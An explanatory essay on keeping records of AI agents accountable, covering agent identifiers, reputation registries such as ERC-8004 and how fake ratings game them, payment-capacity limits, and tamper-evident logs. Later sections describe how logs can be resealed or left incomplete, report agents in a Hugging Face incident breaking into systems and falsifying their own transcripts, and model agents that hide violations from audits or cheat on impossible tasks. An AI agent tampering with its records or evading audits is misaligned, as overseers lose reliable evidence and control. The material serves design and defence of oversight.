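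Friedman and Resnick's result concerns records as a way to motivate good conduct. Free names do less damage when a record is used as a sign of skill. Agents can abandon bad records by changing names, so an agent with no history may have a bad one under another name, but 3,000 good runs are still evidence of competence. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which skilled players sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes a good name a weaker sign of skill but still a useful one. In another of his models, owners have a reason to keep behaving well until they retire because they can sell their names.

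### Identifiers for agents

The 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues would give every instance, roughly one chat session or run, a two-part identifier, with one part for the system and one for the instance. Switching to a different model or training it further would change the system part. A session that the user saves and reloads would keep its identifier, because earlier incidents may help explain what it does next. If the user splits a session into two branches, each branch would get a new identifier linked to the original.

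If someone copied the purchasing agent a thousand times after a forged email had put a false account number in its memory, an investigator could follow the links from any copy back to the session that read the email. But a user can avoid a link by pasting the old conversation into a new session, and the proposal leaves open how people who run agents without a hosting company would get identifiers.

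Chan and colleagues compare their identifiers to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up its maintenance and incident history. Hu and colleagues object that an aircraft's frame is stable and changes to it require a new certificate, whereas an agent can change without notice and keep the same number. The objection is partly unfair, since Chan and colleagues' proposal does require a new number for a new model. But the proposal relies on the company that runs the system to issue that number, and it treats the agent's instructions only as information that an identifier may link to. Companies don't always keep such information up to date. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described its risks.

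*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding certificates, in which an auditor or someone else vouches for a particular claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how closely people supervise it. The issuer could revoke a certificate when the claim stopped being true. Certification can fail, and the paper gives the example of a company then called TRUSTe, which often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

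### Tying the record to a configuration

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) goes further by treating the program itself as the identity. A cryptographic proof shows that the registered program is the one that ran, and a biometric check links it to the person operating it. An operator who secretly substituted other code would fail the proof. This addresses the most worrying kind of laundering, although an unchanged program can still behave badly in new situations.

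It is harder to decide which changes should start a new record. Hu and colleagues want any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory to trigger a fresh evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Under this rule, if the purchasing agent does ten runs a day and saves a supplier's telephone number every evening, its record would never exceed ten runs. Even if all ten were clean, its failure rate could be as high as 26%. The rule would also reward an operator for leaving a known fault unfixed to keep a good record.

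Hu and colleagues admit that this problem is open. They also say that an identity can't realistically reflect every change in real time, which makes the strict form of their first safeguard look doubtful. The safeguard still includes a reputation, with a rule for when to reset it.

A company could instead keep the old record and give it less weight the more has changed, which would require some way to measure change. A new telephone number would leave the record's weight almost the same, while a new model would reduce the record to background information.

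### Scoring an update

In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (June 2026), Leshin, Shah and Timmis tried to measure one trait in skill files, which are text files that tell an agent how to do particular jobs. The trait was the tendency to seek sensitive data such as passwords. They took 63 public skills and wrote an altered version of each that clearly increased or decreased the trait. Five skills got one version of each kind, which made 68 pairs of original and altered files. Each pair has a label from −1, if the altered file is much more protective, to +1, if it is much more data-seeking. The researchers labelled some pairs themselves and corrected a language model's labels for the rest.

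The method has three steps:

1. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as numbers, turns the old and new files into lists of 4,096 numbers. The program scales both lists to the same length.
2. It subtracts the old list from the new one and scales the difference to length 1. The result, *d*, keeps the direction of the change and discards its size.
3. A regression on the labelled pairs finds the direction *w* that best matches an increase in data-seeking. The score of an update is *d* · *w* + *b*, where *b* is a constant.

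Leshin and colleagues scored each pair with a regression fitted to the other 67. The method got the direction of the change right for 62 of the 68 pairs, or 91.2%. Its ranking of the updates by severity correlated at 0.82 with the labels, where 1 would be the same order. All six mistakes had scores close to zero. Keyword rules got only 63.2% right, partly because they can't easily tell a file that protects passwords from one that collects them. GPT-5.4 got all 68 right when simply asked whether each edit raised or lowered the trait.

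That last result makes the method less impressive, but the method may still be useful because it is fast, gives the same score every time and lets an auditor inspect the formula. Leshin and colleagues suggest that a language model may be the better choice when a serious decision depends directly on the score.

The altered files all contained a clear change in one direction, but most real updates are routine, so the study gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary edits, the figure a company would need most. In a trial on a working agent, the highest score went to an update that let the agent log in to other machines and set up new ones. This result is encouraging, but it is only one case.

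The score also covers only a small part of what can change. An instruction to split large orders does not involve seeking sensitive data, so this trait would miss it. A new model leaves the skill files untouched, so the method would find no change on the night the model was replaced, even though that was the agent's biggest change. The method also relies on the agent's operator to hand over the real files. Leshin and colleagues intend it for parties that already cooperate, and say it does not stop someone from substituting fake files.

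Adding up the scores creates further problems. Leshin and colleagues suggest summing a skill's scores over successive updates to estimate its current level. Because each score ignores the size of the edit, ten trivial edits could outweigh one drastic one. To estimate the whole agent's risk, they weight each skill by how often the agent uses it. Suppose one skill has a 50% chance of causing a violation and accounts for one use in a thousand, while the others are perfectly safe. The weighted formula puts the agent's risk at about 0.07%, although the chance that some skill causes a violation is 50%.

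### Making the operator answer for it

The operator has most of what Hu and colleagues find missing in the agent. A company persists when it replaces a model, it loses money when customers leave, and it can change its practices after a penalty. Chan and colleagues compare linking an agent to a legal person with putting a licence plate on a car. A trusted intermediary could hold the person's name and reveal it only when someone has a claim, which would preserve some of the anonymity that whistleblowers and others depend on.

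Hu and colleagues think this works today but will fail in stages. Most agents now run on services with identifiable operators. As agents hire other agents, the human at the end of the chain may take the blame for conduct he barely understood or controlled. Eventually some agents will have no human operator, and Hu and colleagues point to blockchain programs that already control their own money.

The middle stage is a real difficulty. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no jurisdiction has yet established a liability framework for autonomous agents, and no technical standard covers the whole chain of delegation. The last stage seems a weaker objection than it first looks, because a supplier can refuse orders from an agent with no operator or demand payment in advance, much as the established players in Friedman and Resnick's model demand dues from a stranger. Whether such agents become common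 will depend partly on how many businesses agree to deal with them.

The operator's record can't replace the agent's, because a careful company with ten good years may still install a bad model. To decide whether to ship 40 chairs on credit, Norvik mainly needs to know whether the company pays its bills. The purchasing manager already knows that, but to decide whether to raise the agent's limit, he needs to know how this model has behaved under these instructions and how many of the 300 runs took place before the last update.

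## Sharing a record as a reputation score

Norvik can't look up how the purchasing agent has behaved, because the log belongs to its customer and contains prices, private emails and bank details. A company that wants strangers to rely on its agent could publish a score instead. A buyer can read "4.8 out of 5 from 300 customers" in a second and compare the agent with others that have never worked for the same company, and the score reveals no business secrets.

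The score leaves out which tasks the agent did, how much was at stake, how long ago it did them and whether its operator has changed the model since. The score would be the same whether the 300 customers each bought a cheap report from the agent or let it run their payroll.

### Reputation and trust

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to agents, separates reputation from trust. It defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that the delegator sets for each task. An agent with a high reputation can therefore still fall below the threshold for a high-stakes task.

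Suppose an agent's history suggests that it fails 1% of its jobs. A firm that pays it €50 for a market report will probably accept that risk, while another that prepays €50,000 for machinery may want a guarantee first. Both firms have read the history correctly. A marketplace that labels every agent above 90 points "trusted" sets one threshold for both of them without knowing what either has at stake.

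Tomašev and colleagues want an agent's authority to depend on its reputation. Agents with a poor reputation would work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, and a sudden fall in an agent's score would immediately cancel its permissions. This would give people reasons to falsify scores. A fraudster would gain from a higher score, and a competitor could halt an agent's work by posting false complaints about it.

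### Standing from easy tasks

An agent can also inflate its score without anyone lying, by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as Tomašev and colleagues warn. Suppose two equally able agents would each succeed at 99% of furniture orders and 70% of lease negotiations. One accepts a hundred of each and has a success rate of 84.5%. The other declines all leases and has a success rate of 99%. Going by the scores, a buyer who needs a lease negotiated would choose the second agent, which has never negotiated one. This gives operators a reason to refuse difficult work.

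Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, in which other parties vouch for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. This would stop furniture orders from counting as evidence about leases, but an agent could still pick the much easier leases. Dividing the record also leaves less evidence about each kind of work. An agent with 1,000 clean jobs spread evenly over 20 kinds has only 50 of each, and by the rule of three its failure rate on any one kind could be as high as 6%.

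### How ERC-8004 works

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for publishing agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single company controls it. The aim is to let agents from different organisations deal with one another without knowing each other beforehand. The standard, still a draft when they published it, went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe its three registries:

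1. In the identity registry, an operator registers an agent and receives a numbered token, which it can later transfer to someone else. The token should link to a file with the agent's name, its abilities and the addresses where others can reach it, but the operator can leave the link empty.
2. In the reputation registry, clients post feedback about the agent.
3. In the validation registry, independent checkers record whether the agent's work was correct, for instance after repeating a computation. Xiong and colleagues found no working version of this registry on the main blockchains they studied.

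A feedback entry contains the agent's number, the client's address, a score with its number of decimal places, and two free-text tags for what the score measures. It can link to a file with more detail, such as the task, the tool used and proof of payment. An entry that the client withdraws is marked as revoked but stays visible. Anyone can reply to an entry. The registry's software stops an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating the agent, but it doesn't require evidence that a reviewer has ever used it.

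The registry has no official overall score. Its software can average the entries, but whoever requests the average has to choose which reviewers to include. According to CryptoSlate, a cryptocurrency news site, the specification warns that summaries that don't filter reviewers are vulnerable to spam and fake reviewers. CryptoSlate also reports that marketplaces, insurers and auditors are supposed to compute their own scores.

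This division of labour is sensible, since an insurer and someone buying a translation care about different things. But it depends on somebody working out which reviewers' ratings should count. Xiong and colleagues mention one firm, Helixa, that calculates its own scores for some agents, but they report that the expected systems for rating reviewers did not yet exist.

### What the registries contained

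Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and feedback entry on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
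| Records with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting a record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged records are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registered agents were placeholders. More than half of those on Ethereum had no link to a registration file, and 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, shared one description of a trading agent. Xiong and colleagues call the services in the table's second row live, but they counted services that a file declared, so the share that worked may be lower. On Base, 41% of the agents with ratings had no link to a registration file when the study ended, so it is hard to tell what their reviewers were rating. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that more than 550,000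 agents had registered in blockchain markets by October, but the total alone is a poor guide to how many do any work.

The scores are also hard to compare. The same field may hold a star rating, a percentage, a response time or revenue in dollars, so an average over all entries can be meaningless. Averaging only the entries with a particular tag doesn't always help. On Ethereum, entries tagged "review" mix scores out of 5 with scores out of 100. A 4 out of 5 and an 80 out of 100 are equivalent, but averaging the raw numbers gives 42.

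Xiong and colleagues also looked at 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. The agents' scores on the two chains were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Nearly all the BNB Smart Chain scores were between 90 and 100, which left little variation to correlate. The Base scores ranged from 40 to 100. So a buyer's impression of an agent could depend heavily on which chain she consulted.

Reviewers might have paid for the services they rated without attaching proof. Xiong and colleagues tested this on Base by checking whether each reviewer had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents commonly use. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Even those payments may have gone to someone other than the rated agent. But a missing payment doesn't prove that a review is fake, because the reviewer may have used a free service or paid another way.

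### One rating past the threshold

Posting feedback costs only a transaction fee, so raising a score is very cheap. Suppose a client hires only agents with an average of at least 90 out of 100, and an agent has four ratings that average 88. Its operator opens a new account and posts a rating of 100. The average becomes

(4 × 88 + 100)/5 = 90.4

and the client will now hire the agent.

If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of top ratings it needs to reach a threshold τ is

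*k* = *n* × (τ − *m*)/(100 − τ), rounded up

For ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each chain needed only one top rating to reach an average of 90, and that 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer. An agent with 40 ratings that average 88 would need eight more top ratings, which would cost about two cents on Base.

These calculations assume that nobody can post a score above 100, but the software accepts values so large that a single entry can move any agent's average to any level. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one score of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

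The study found that a rating on Base cost $0.0027, while the median agent there had received $0.70, or 259 times as much, counting only agents to which the researchers could trace payments. But an agent's past income doesn't show how much a cheat could steal with a false score, and a median of 70 cents suggests that few people were relying on these scores for anything valuable.

The attack also works only on clients who count ratings from unknown accounts. A client can avoid it by counting only reviewers she already trusts, but then she learns nothing about agents those reviewers haven't tried, which are the ones for which she most needs a public reputation.

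### Reviewers with the same source of money

A new account needs a little currency to pay its first fees. Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent money to each reviewer, who first sent money to that sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose money led back to the same source, including across chains. The flagged reviewers wrote 41% of the feedback on Ethereum, 96% on BNB Smart Chain and 93% on Base.

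Some of the behaviour Xiong and colleagues found is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator used a single smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten scores of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction. The funding rule would have missed this group because it excludes money from smart contracts. The researchers found the group by separately tracing who operated the contract. An operator could also avoid detection under the rule by funding each account from a different source.

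The rule can also flag innocent people. Two strangers who bought their first currency from the same exchange may have the same first funder, and Xiong and colleagues describe no exclusion for exchanges' ordinary accounts. A platform that pays its new customers' first fees would create the same problem. Platforms do set things up for many users at once. One account on Base registered 6,975 agents and transferred nearly all of them to different addresses. If honest reviewers often share a funder, a shared funder has a low likelihood ratio.

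The records that declare a proof of payment give a reason to take this worry seriously. The rule flagged 713 of the 770 such records on Base. Xiong and colleagues traced 669 of the 770 to real payments, so at least 612 were both flagged and linked to a real payment. The reviewers who left these records may be genuine customers, colluders who paid themselves, or people who copied a reference to someone else's payment from the public ledger.

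Coordinated reviewers aren't necessarily dishonest. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with one funder posted 21,863 scores for 312 agents, and 73% of those scores were exactly 70. An automated testing service might produce a similar pattern. For agents on that chain that also had unflagged feedback, removing the flagged records typically raised their scores by about 9 points, so the flagged reviewers there were not simply inflating scores. On Ethereum, removing flagged records typically lowered scores by 11 points.

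If the flags are right, about 1,230 agents across the three chains, or 0.7% of all registered agents, have a valid file, a listed service and at least one independent rating. If every flag is wrong, the number is 5,267, or 3%. In either case, the registries would be of little use to most buyers.

### Requiring proof of payment

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each feedback record refer to a verifiable interaction, such as a completed payment. The registry would have to check that the payment reached the rated agent before the review was submitted, because reviewers can currently enter anything in the field for that reference. This would exclude reviewers who never bought anything.

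But an operator could still pay its own agent from another account. If a platform keeps 1% of each payment, a hundred fake €10 sales cost the operator only €10, because the rest of the money returns to it. A competitor could also buy an agent's cheapest service and post a false complaint. Honest users of free services could no longer leave a rating unless the registry accepted some other proof.

The check would also be hard to carry out. Of the 669 payments that Xiong and colleagues traced, 668 went into one shared escrow account, which holds buyers' money until the work is done. The deposit doesn't identify the agent that eventually gets paid, so anyone running the check would first have to link each deposit to an agent.

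### Weighting the reviewers

They also propose replacing the average with a median and limiting scores to a fixed range, so that one extreme rating can't ruin an agent's reputation. The registry would also limit each reviewer's influence, since one reviewer on Base posted 1,181 records about a single agent. These changes help agents with many honest ratings, but the rated agents on Base have only 4.3 ratings each on average. To control the median for an agent with four honest ratings, an attacker needs five fake ones, which cost about 1.4 cents.

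Counting all accounts with the same funder as one reviewer would make fake reviews more expensive, though a determined fraudster could still find several sources of money. It would also reduce the influence of unrelated people who funded their accounts through the same exchange.

A score can give more weight to reviewers who have good reputations. This makes new accounts less useful to a cheat, but it also gives honest newcomers little influence, and established reviewers can sell theirs. Xiong and colleagues suggest a deposit that a reviewer forfeits after losing a dispute. This would deter some false reviews, but somebody has to judge the disputes, and few customers would risk a deposit to review a 70-cent purchase.

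### Limiting the money at risk

AgentValve, designed by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much money honest agents can have at risk with dishonest ones, without trying to calculate an accurate score. Each participant trusts others up to a set amount of money. A buyer can pay a stranger only if a chain of these relationships connects them, with enough unused trust at every link. If the purchasing company trusts Telmar up to €20, and Telmar trusts a new dealer up to €10, the company can pay the dealer up to €10.

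A payment of €10 works as follows:

1. A program outside the blockchain finds the route from the company through Telmar to the dealer.
2. A smart contract checks the route, pays the dealer and reserves €10 of capacity on both links.
3. If the company is satisfied, the contract releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct link of €10 from the company to the dealer. If the company gives a neutral answer or none, the contract only releases the capacity. If the company complains, the contract permanently removes €10 from both links.

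Every route from an honest agent to a dishonest one must at some point cross a link from the honest group to the dishonest group. At any moment, therefore,

total possible payment loss ≤ total capacity of the links from honest to dishonest agents

If honest agents have extended €20 to a group of fraudsters, the group can't put more than €20 at risk at one time, even if it creates 10,000 fake agents that praise one another. Tests with up to 10,000 fake agents stayed within this limit, consistent with the proof, whereas rules based on the number of good ratings or the volume of sales let the exposure grow in proportion to the number of fakes. The tests can't show how real buyers would use the system.

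AgentValve also blocks honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments of at most about $12. Even with the loosest limits on routes, only half went through, mostly because there was too little trust in the network to support the rest. In a denser artificial network of 8,192 participants, all the payments went through. AgentValve would therefore block the most trade in a young market where most participants are strangers.

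The bound applies only at any one moment, so losses can add up over time. A seller who deals honestly gains capacity from each satisfied buyer and can later cheat for a larger amount, like the contractor whose spending limit rises. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline for complaints, the system releases the capacity. A fraudster could then reuse €20 of capacity ten times and take €200 in total.

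Dishonest buyers can also tie up capacity by not answering until the deadline, or destroy it with false complaints. With routes of up to ten links, they can destroy at most nine times as much capacity as they have paid to honest sellers, including payments that were later refunded. New sellers can buy their first capacity for a non-refundable fee equal to that capacity, which discourages operators from repeatedly discarding names with bad records. That capacity comes from a few founding participants, and the proof assumes that they are honest.

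The limit also applies only to the payment. A company that hires an agent for €20 and gives it access to the supplier register could lose €9,200 if the agent enters the wrong bank account.

### What customers can judge

Facilities would probably give the purchasing agent five stars, because it found the lowest price and the 40 chairs arrived. Facilities wouldn't know that the agent had split the order or changed Norvik's account number without a phone call. A customer's rating records satisfaction with the result, and even an honest, paying customer usually hasn't seen the actions that produced it.

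An agent can also get a low rating for good conduct. If the agent had waited two days for a manager's approval, Facilities might have given it three stars. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent can lose standing unfairly by carrying out a user's malicious instructions, so anyone investigating a complaint has to separate the agent's failures from the user's.

They recommend monitoring the process as well as the outcome when a task is long or critical, or when the method matters as much as the result. Reputation could then include how well the agent followed safety rules and how clearly it explained its reasoning. Its explanations are weaker evidence than its actions, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its decision.

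Somebody has to read the log to score the process, but the company had good reasons not to publish it. The company could let an outside auditor read the log and publish answers to specific questions, such as how many bank details the agent changed without a phone call. Norvik would learn much more from those answers than from a star rating, and the company's prices and emails would stay private. The auditor could still reach the wrong answer if the company handed over an incomplete log.

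## Keeping a record complete, unaltered and permanent

An auditor who answers Norvik's questions from the purchasing agent's log assumes that the log recorded every action, that nobody has changed an entry, and that the entries she needs still exist. A log can have some of these properties without the others. If the agent paid someone through a tool that wasn't connected to the log, the auditor will miss the payment even if nobody has changed an entry. A complete and unaltered set of March entries will still be lost if the company deletes its logs after six months.

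Cryptography protects well against changed entries but less well against missing ones. How long to keep the entries depends on law and judgement, and keeping them forever is not obviously best.

### A chain of three entries

A log is tamper-evident if a reader can detect later changes to its stored entries. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, a short code computed from that entry's text. Changing one character of a text produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

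Suppose the purchasing agent's log contained only entries 6, 7 and 9. The table shortens each hash to four characters from the usual 64.

| Entry | Action | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Open a message about Norvik's new bank account | none | 4f1a |
| 7 | Replace Norvik's account number | 4f1a | b83c |
| 9 | Pay two Norvik invoices, €9,200 | b83c | 27de |

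Someone at the company wants to hide the change of account number, so he edits entry 7 to read "View Norvik's account number". Its hash becomes 90b5, but entry 9 still contains the original hash, b83c. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

He can repair it, though, because computing a hash requires no password. He writes 90b5 into entry 9, which changes that entry's hash too. Entry 9 is the last, so nothing in the file contradicts the new version. On a longer log he would have to recompute every later entry, which takes a computer very little time.

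Deleting entry 7 works the same way. Entry 9 then points to a hash that no remaining entry has, so he replaces b83c with 4f1a and recomputes the rest, which is called resealing the chain. The file now records that the agent read a message and later paid two invoices, and it passes every check.

An auditor can detect this with the help of an outside witness, a party the company doesn't control. Each evening, say, the recorder sends the witness the number of entries and the latest hash. After entry 9 the witness holds "3 entries, 27de". The resealed log has two entries and a different final hash, so the auditor can tell that someone rewrote it. If the log has since grown to 50 entries, she compares the hash of the third entry with the hash the witness stored. The witness never sees the entries and learns nothing about Norvik.

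However, the witness can't show her what the missing entry contained. For that she needs a copy that the forger couldn't reach. The witness also doesn't protect entries written since its last visit, because the company can still rewrite those before anyone outside has seen their hash.

Sharif's draft format for agent logs lets an agent digitally sign each entry with its private key. This stops outsiders from resealing the chain, but it doesn't stop anyone who holds the key, which may well include the company that runs the agent.

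### Three designs

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and tested a system with a public blockchain as the witness. It works in four steps:

1. The recorder turns each action into an entry with eight parts: what the agent proposed, which policy checks ran, whether a person approved, what actually ran, what changed, what the agent had read beforehand, which software versions it used, and who delegated the task to it. It leaves out the model's written reasoning.
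2. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one.
3. After every 100 entries, the recorder hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that an entry belongs to the batch, the company needs to show only that entry and about seven hashes, and the other 99 entries stay private.
4. The recorder combines the batch's final hash with that of the previous batch and publishes the result on the blockchain.

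To test the system, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions. The table shows the share of attacks that each version detected.

| Attack | Chain only | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
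| Present a second version of the history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed one edit and one deletion in ten because there is no later entry to check the last one against. None of the versions raised a false alarm.

The 90% figures overstate how well the plain chain detects tampering. A forger who reseals everything after his edit leaves no mismatch to find, so the edits in this test must have left the later hashes unchanged. Resealing creates a second, internally consistent history, and in the last row only the published hashes exposed one. The perfect scores in the last column follow from how hashes work, provided the recorder published the right hash before the forgery, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

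Recording an entry took only about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, publishing the hashes for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. A forger who has taken over the machine can rewrite entries until their batch of 100 is full and its hash is published. An agent that takes one action a second fills a batch in under two minutes, but one that writes 30 entries a day would leave some of them exposed for more than three days, so slow agents need to publish on a schedule as well. An operator can also delay publication on purpose, and only someone who watches for late hashes will notice.

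Many companies don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal checks. If the purchasing company and Norvik have already agreed on an auditor, a service that signs and dates hashes may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. A public blockchain is useful mainly in disputes between parties who never agreed on a witness.

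Brian Kuan's halo-record is a smaller tool, a free Python package that developers can add to an agent with one line of code. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, the package stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of raw inputs, and anyone can check the chain without the vendor's permission. The redaction looks for common formats of passwords and personal data, so it will presumably miss a sentence describing someone's illness. Kuan says software vendors adopt the log because it helps them close deals with cautious customers, although most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

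He plans to fund the work by running a paid witness service, so he has an interest in telling people they need a witness. But he is right that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customers. A witness paid by vendors has a weaker version of the same problem, which is familiar to financial auditors.

The August 2026 revision of Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* is a proposal, not a standard; it describes itself as a work in progress and expires in February 2027. It covers more administrative detail than halo-record, including reasons for refusals and rules about when to write an entry. For instance, before a high-risk system changes anything outside itself or moves money, the recorder must log the authorisation, and it adds another entry with the result afterwards.

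The draft starts a separate chain for each session, and the first entry of a session has no predecessor. In the purchasing log, runs A to D would therefore be four separate chains. Editing one entry of run B would break its chain, but someone could delete the whole run, including the changed account number, without breaking any chain. The draft recommends storing each session's final hash in a separate system that only allows additions, and companies that adopt the format should treat this as essential.

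### Actions that never reach the log

None of these designs can prove that the recorder captured every action. Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness a "non-goal" of their system. If an action bypasses the recorder, no hash of it exists, and the witness will still confirm the log that lacks it. Their system can detect that an entire published batch is missing, but not that someone suppressed an entry before the recorder sealed the batch.

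A log is more reliable if the agent doesn't write it. Sharif's draft lets agents with weak identity checks write their own logs, but recommends an independent recorder for the rest, such as a gateway that every tool call has to pass through. The gateway records these calls even if the agent tries to hide them, but misses anything that takes another route. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The company then couldn't quietly switch off the recorder, although a stolen hardware key could still defeat the proof.

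An older and cheaper check for purchases is to compare the log with the bank statement, which lists every payment, and with the supplier's invoices. If the statement shows €9,200 going to Norvik and the log has no matching entry, the log is incomplete. Being able to compare records in this way is one advantage of the separate, linked records that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose. The check works only for actions that someone else also records, so it would miss an unlogged look at the salaries file.

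Software can also lose entries by accident. Kuan told Help Net Security that Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the logs of the agents that broke into its systems in July. Sharif's draft requires an agent that resumes after a crash to add an entry marking the gap, which lets an auditor see the gap and ask about it.

### More audits, better hiding

Agents may also tamper with the evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of some of their own transcripts, though only on a small scale.

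The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden published a model of this problem in an October 2026 working paper, which Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* summarises. In the model, a provider sets an agent's objective and decides how often to inspect its actions. The agent takes either an authorised path or an unauthorised one, and if it takes the unauthorised one, it can spend effort hiding what it did. More frequent inspection deters some agents from breaking the rules, but gives those that still break them a stronger reason to hide it.

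An example with invented numbers shows how both effects arise. Two agents can each break a rule once a week. One gains 5 points each time it does so and the other gains 10, but either loses 100 points if caught. An agent can give up 4 points to hide the evidence, and an audit then finds it only one time in five.

If the company audits 3% of the time, an open violation has an expected penalty of 3 points. An agent that hid it would lose 4 points plus an expected penalty of 0.6, so both agents break the rule openly. Over a hundred weeks they commit 200 violations, and the company catches about six.

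Now the company raises the audit rate to 8%. An open violation has an expected penalty of 8 points, and a hidden one has an expected total loss of 5.6. The agent that stands to gain 5 points stops committing violations. The agent that stands to gain 10 continues, but hides the evidence. There are now 100 violations in a hundred weeks, and the company catches fewer than two of them. Violations have fallen by half, but the number in the audit reports has fallen by almost three-quarters. A manager who reads only the reports will think the policy has worked much better than it has.

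To deter the remaining agent by audits alone, the company would have to audit more than 30% of the time. If the agent couldn't hide the evidence, just over 10% would be enough. If the penalty were also 1,000 points, just over 1% would be enough. But if the agent could destroy all the evidence by giving up 4 points, it would gain 6 points from every violation, regardless of the penalty or how often the company audited.

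Gans and Holden identify three conditions under which rare, random audits can deter every type of agent in their model. Evidence of a violation must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must not know before it acts whether it will be audited, and the provider must be able to build strong enough penalties into the agent's objective. An outside witness and a copy of the record beyond the agent's reach help meet the first condition. A monitor that reads every fourth run in a predictable order would fail the second.

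The third condition is the hardest to be sure of. The model assumes an agent that weighs penalties against gains, but a developer who trains a language model with penalties can't be certain whether it has learned to do this or something else. As Market Business News points out, the result is a theoretical prediction, not a measured failure rate. Its practical advice to keep logs where the agent can't change them is still sound, even if the agent has no interest in changing them.

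Gans and Holden also consider an agent that is given an impossible task and earns credit only for finishing it. An honest attempt would earn nothing, so if the worst punishment for cheating is losing that credit, the agent risks nothing by cheating. If it can earn some credit for reporting that it can't safely finish the task, it has something to lose.

*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the Hugging Face attack and finds that a more credible check can strengthen the incentive to tamper with evidence, while cutting off the agents' access to the infrastructure works whatever they believe about getting caught. It adds that the possibility of detection alone would deter agents less and less if they watched others attack for days without consequences. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models regulators and firms. It finds that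 when people have to review every case an AI system flags, a regulator that buys more detection without adding reviewers may get a longer queue and little extra deterrence. A company that doubles its audits of agents without adding reviewers could easily make the same mistake.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets logging rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

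Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Sharif's draft still gives the old date and wrongly attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26. Its recommendation to keep logs for twelve months for high-risk systems and six months for others is not legally binding.

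An agent that buys office chairs is almost certainly not high-risk, so the Act's logging rules would not cover it. The rules also don't require a hash chain or a witness, so a high-risk system could satisfy Article 12 with logs that its operator can rewrite.

Data-protection law limits how long records can be kept. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. The GDPR sets no general time limit, so the organisation has to be able to explain the period it chooses, and the chance that the data might be useful one day is a poor explanation. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, although it may refuse if another law requires it to keep them.

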